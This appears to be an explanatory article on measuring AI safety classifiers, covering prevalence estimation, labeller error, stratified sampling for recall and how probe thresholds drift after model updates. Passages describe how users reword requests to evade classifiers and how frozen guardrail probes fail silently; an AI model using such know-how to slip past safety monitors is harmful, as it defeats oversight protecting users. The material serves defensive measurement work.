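The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages, so a prevalence needs a unit as much as a flag rate does. (For suicide, the definitions differ too. The figure for messages includes implicit signs, while the one for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent.)

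A detector that judged single messages with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have a precision of 0.31 for signs of suicidal thoughts and 0.08 for signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's figures show that a prevalence near one in 10,000 is realistic for some things a company wants to detect, but they don't show how often people ask for help with weapons or fraud. Prevalence can be much higher in public posts. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, mention a Facebook estimate of 2 posts in 1,000 for hate speech, which is 20 times the one-in-10,000 rate.

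OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change estimates of such rare events. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, show why, using the system that Pinterest runs every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. A language model labels the sampled content. If it has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, and the true prevalence is $\pi$, then

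$$\text{measured prevalence} = r\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

If the true prevalence is 0.1%, a labeller with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1% gives a measured prevalence of 0.19%, nearly double the true figure. About half of the items it marks as violations are false positives. OpenAI's lowest figure is 0.01% of messages, and a labeller that wrongly marked one message in 10,000 could produce that whole estimate from false positives.

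Solving the equation for $\pi$ corrects the error, provided that someone knows $r$ and $f$:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{measured prevalence} - f}{r - f}$$

In the example, this correction gives a prevalence of 0.1%. But if the labeller's false-positive rate were 0.05%, the true prevalence would be 0.16%, and if it were 0.15%, the prevalence would be 0.04%. Telling those rates apart takes thousands of carefully checked benign items. Dobi and colleagues add that the labeller's false positives are usually borderline material, so the uncorrected figure does reflect something users saw, even though that material doesn't violate the written policy.

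### When a sample shows no errors

Suppose a classifier flags none of the 1,000 benign items in a test set. Every flag is then correct, and measured precision is 1. To see what false-positive rates are still plausible, we can ask how high the rate $F$ could be before 1,000 clean results became unlikely. Setting the chance of such a result to 5% gives

$$(1-F)^{1000} = 0.05, \qquad F \approx 0.003$$

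The true rate could therefore be 0.3%. At that rate, with a recall of 0.9 and a prevalence of 0.1%, precision would be about 23%. When a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the number of items gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the error rate.

| Benign items, none flagged | Upper limit on the false-positive rate | Lowest plausible precision, 0.1% prevalence | Lowest plausible precision, 0.01% prevalence |
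|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.97 | 0.75 |

When harm is ten times rarer, the test needs ten times as many benign items to support the same claim. A large random sample of traffic can supply them with little labelling. If the classifier flags only 50 items in 100,000, a reviewer can count the false positives by checking only those 50, because an unflagged item can't be a false positive.

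There is no such shortcut for recall. In the earlier example, the classifier flagged 500 of a million queries, 90 of them correctly. If reviewers label 10,000 random unflagged queries and find no harm, then by the rule of three, up to 0.03% of the unflagged queries, or about 300, could still be harmful. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 23% (90/390) to 100%.

To show that recall was at least 0.9, reviewers would have to rule out more than 10 misses among 999,500 unflagged queries. They would need to label roughly a quarter of a million randomly sampled queries and find no harm in any of them, and the labels would have to be almost perfect. If the labeller wrongly marked 0.1% of benign queries as harmful, a sample of 10,000 benign queries would produce about ten apparent misses. Scaled up to all the unflagged queries, that would be about 1,000 misses, and estimated recall would fall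 to 8%.

### Sampling by score

Most unflagged traffic has very low scores and contains almost no harm, so random sampling wastes most of the labels. The alternative is to divide the traffic into bands by score and label a larger share of the items in the higher bands. Each harmful item that reviewers find then stands for as many items as one label represents in its band. If band $h$ has $N_h$ items, and reviewers label $n_h$ of them and find $x_h$ harmful, then

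$$\text{estimated misses} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{n_h}\,x_h$$

Here is how 10,000 labels might be divided among the 999,500 unflagged queries.

| Score band | Queries | Labelled | Harmful found | Queries per label | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 4,500 | 1,500 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Middle | 45,000 | 3,000 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Low | 950,000 | 5,500 | 0 | 173 | 0 |

The weighted estimate is 30 misses, which gives a recall of 90/120, or 0.75. A random sample of 10,000 queries would probably have contained none of those 30. Without the weights, the six harmful queries among the 10,000 labeled would have given an estimate of about 600 misses and a recall of 0.13, because the sample heavily overrepresents high-scoring queries by design.

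Wei and colleagues tested this approach on about 1.7 million public comments, of which about 100,000 were toxic. Their moderation system was a simple keyword filter with 58% precision and 33% recall, and 4.1% of the comments it left up were toxic. Estimating that share to within a fifth of its value would narrow recall to between 28.9% and 37.9%. Sampling by a separate trained classifier's scores saved up to half of the labels that random sampling needed, but it saved none with the worst choices of score bands and labels per band.

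The bands reduce the number of labels needed only if the scores are informative. The estimate is unbiased either way, because people label the sampled items and the weights correct for the uneven sampling. Wei and colleagues recommend bands with equal numbers of items and a small pilot sample in each, to show where more labels would reduce the uncertainty most.

The savings are smaller where harm is very rare. With random sampling, estimating a share of 4.1% to within a fifth of its value takes about 2,200 labels, but a share of one in 10,000 takes nearly a million. Sampling by score band still leaves doubt about the lowest scores. In the table, all 5,500 labeled queries in the low band were harmless, but the band could still contain about 520 misses, which would put recall at about 14%. This limit is lower than the random sample's because the low band received fewer labels. A separate classifier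 helps because it may give high scores to some of the harmful queries that the deployed one scored low.

Pinterest's system gives each item its own chance of selection instead of using bands. The chance rises with the item's views and risk score, and a small constant keeps it above zero. The system then weights each sampled item by the inverse of that chance. Over a year of daily runs in three policy areas, Dobi and colleagues found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as when they sampled by views alone.

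Relying too much on the score can widen the confidence interval. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, multiplying by the score made the interval 46% narrower. Multiplying by its fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as multiplying by the score itself, because a few low-scoring items then carried enormous weights. Making the score less accurate left the estimate unbiased but widened the interval by up to 63%.

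*Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020), a paper about Facebook, combines classifier scores for all items with labels for a small subset. It aims to estimate an upper bound on prevalence that has at least a 97.5% chance of being correct. Such a bound also gives a lower limit on recall. If a classifier catches 90 harmful queries per million and prevalence is at most 390 per million, recall is at least 23%. The bound's accuracy depends on how well the statistical model describes the classifier's errors, which is hardest to check at low scores, where labelled violations are scarce.

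### Why a threshold drifts

All these measurements describe one period. A threshold that gives a false-positive rate of 0.05% in March may give a different one in June, even if the classifier has not changed.

The users may have changed. If a product becomes popular with chemistry students, its benign traffic looks more like the harmful requests that a weapons classifier was built to catch. The flag rate is easy to monitor and can warn of this change, and labelling some of the flags helps to explain it. Suppose the rate doubles from 0.05% to 0.10%. If precision is still 18%, the classifier is catching twice as much harm as before. If precision has halved to 9%, it is catching the same amount, and the extra flags are all false alarms.

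People who want harmful answers also adapt, and the flag rate barely changes when they do. If they learn to word requests in ways that halve the classifier's recall, the classifier catches 45 harmful queries per million instead of 90, and flags fall from 500 to 455. An operator could mistake that 9% drop for ordinary variation. To detect the loss, the operator has to keep sampling unflagged traffic and adding new kinds of harmful request to the test set.

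Model updates are a less obvious cause. Probes depend on the exact version of the model whose activations they read, and the newer Constitutional Classifiers include one. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested probes by setting each one's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replacing the underlying model with another public version while leaving the probe and threshold unchanged.

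Replacing a base version of Mistral 7B with the version tuned to follow instructions raised the false-positive rate the most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC only fell from 0.917 to 0.911. Recall at the fixed threshold rose from 0.40 to 0.79, but at a prevalence of 0.1%, precision would still fall from 3.8% to 0.5%. Another Mistral update lowered recall from 0.738 to 0.365 and cut the false-positive rate to about a twentieth of its earlier value. AUROC again barely changed.

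AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same when an update raises every score by the same amount, even if more benign prompts then exceed the old threshold. In Shire and Kim's tests, shifts in the average and spread of the benign scores accounted for most of the change in the false-positive rate.

Across 18 combinations of update and dataset, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. Eight of the ten increases came from a set of tests that mostly replaced base models with instruction-tuned ones, a bigger change than most product updates. In the other set, three of nine updates changed the rate by a factor of two or more. Chatbot updates would not have this effect on a guard model that runs separately and reads only text, but they could still change the responses the guard judges.

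An operator who has kept a set of benign prompts can easily correct the false-positive rate by choosing a new threshold. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim tested this, scoring 1,000 benign prompts with the updated model and resetting the threshold brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. A new threshold can't restore a probe's ability to separate harmful prompts from benign ones. In the worst case above, recall was 0.35 after the threshold was reset, compared with 0.40 before the update.

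Stored prompts go out of date as users change. Setting the threshold to flag a fixed share of recent unlabelled traffic avoids the need for stored prompts, but it works only while prevalence is steady. When Shire and Kim raised the harmful share of the traffic from 1% to 5% after the update, a threshold set this way caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts, because the new harmful prompts filled the top of the ranking and pushed the threshold up.

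Operators also change their safeguards deliberately. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that just after Fable 5's launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to a weaker model, but that Fable 5 answered it normally by the time the article was published. One question is weak evidence of a new threshold or classifier, but Anthropic said it was working to reduce such false positives, so flag rates from a launch week may not last.

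Dobi and colleagues warn that the labeller can also drift, because companies update the language models that others use for labelling. Dobi and colleagues therefore fix the model version where possible and keep checking its labels against human ones. They also found that day-to-day changes in measured prevalence often come more from labelling decisions and the mix of topics than from sampling error, and labelling more items reduces only the sampling error.

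### What a published curve should state

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation, without defining accuracy. Wei and colleagues show how uninformative an accuracy figure could be. Their keyword filter was almost 95% accurate but missed two thirds of the toxic comments. Where one item in 10,000 is harmful, a system that flags nothing is 99.99% accurate. Wei and colleagues argue that the law should be read as requiring precision and recall.

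Precision and recall also need context before anyone can apply them elsewhere. The table lists what a reader needs to know about a published curve, using an invented classifier as an example.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Prevalence in the test set | 100 harmful and 10,000 benign queries, so 1% |
| Source of the harmful items | random sample of confirmed cases from March, including cases found by searching unflagged traffic |
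| Source of the benign items | random sample of March traffic, with hard negatives in a separate test |
| Labelling | two reviewers using a published policy, a third where they disagreed, and nobody shown the classifier's score |
| Scoring rule | difference between the "yes" and "no" outputs in 32-bit arithmetic, tied items grouped, area by average precision |
| Counts at the operating point | 90 of 100 harmful and 10 of 10,000 benign queries flagged |
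| 95% intervals | recall 0.83 to 0.94, false-positive rate 0.05% to 0.18% |

The counts matter because a recall of 0.90 could mean the classifier caught 90 of 100 harmful items or 9 of 10, and with 9 of 10 the confidence interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.98. If the classifier is already running, its developer can also report the flag rate on live traffic, with the dates covered and whether the rate is per query, conversation or session.

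Readers can use the last two rows to work out precision for their own product. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the estimated precision is 0.47. Brabec and colleagues calculate the lower limit from the lowest recall and the highest false-positive rate, and the upper limit from the highest recall and the lowest false-positive rate. Here the limits are 0.31 and 0.66. Each interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate, so the chance that both do is about 90%. For a product where one query in 10,000 is harmful, the same counts give an estimate of 0.08, with limits of 0.04 and 0.16.
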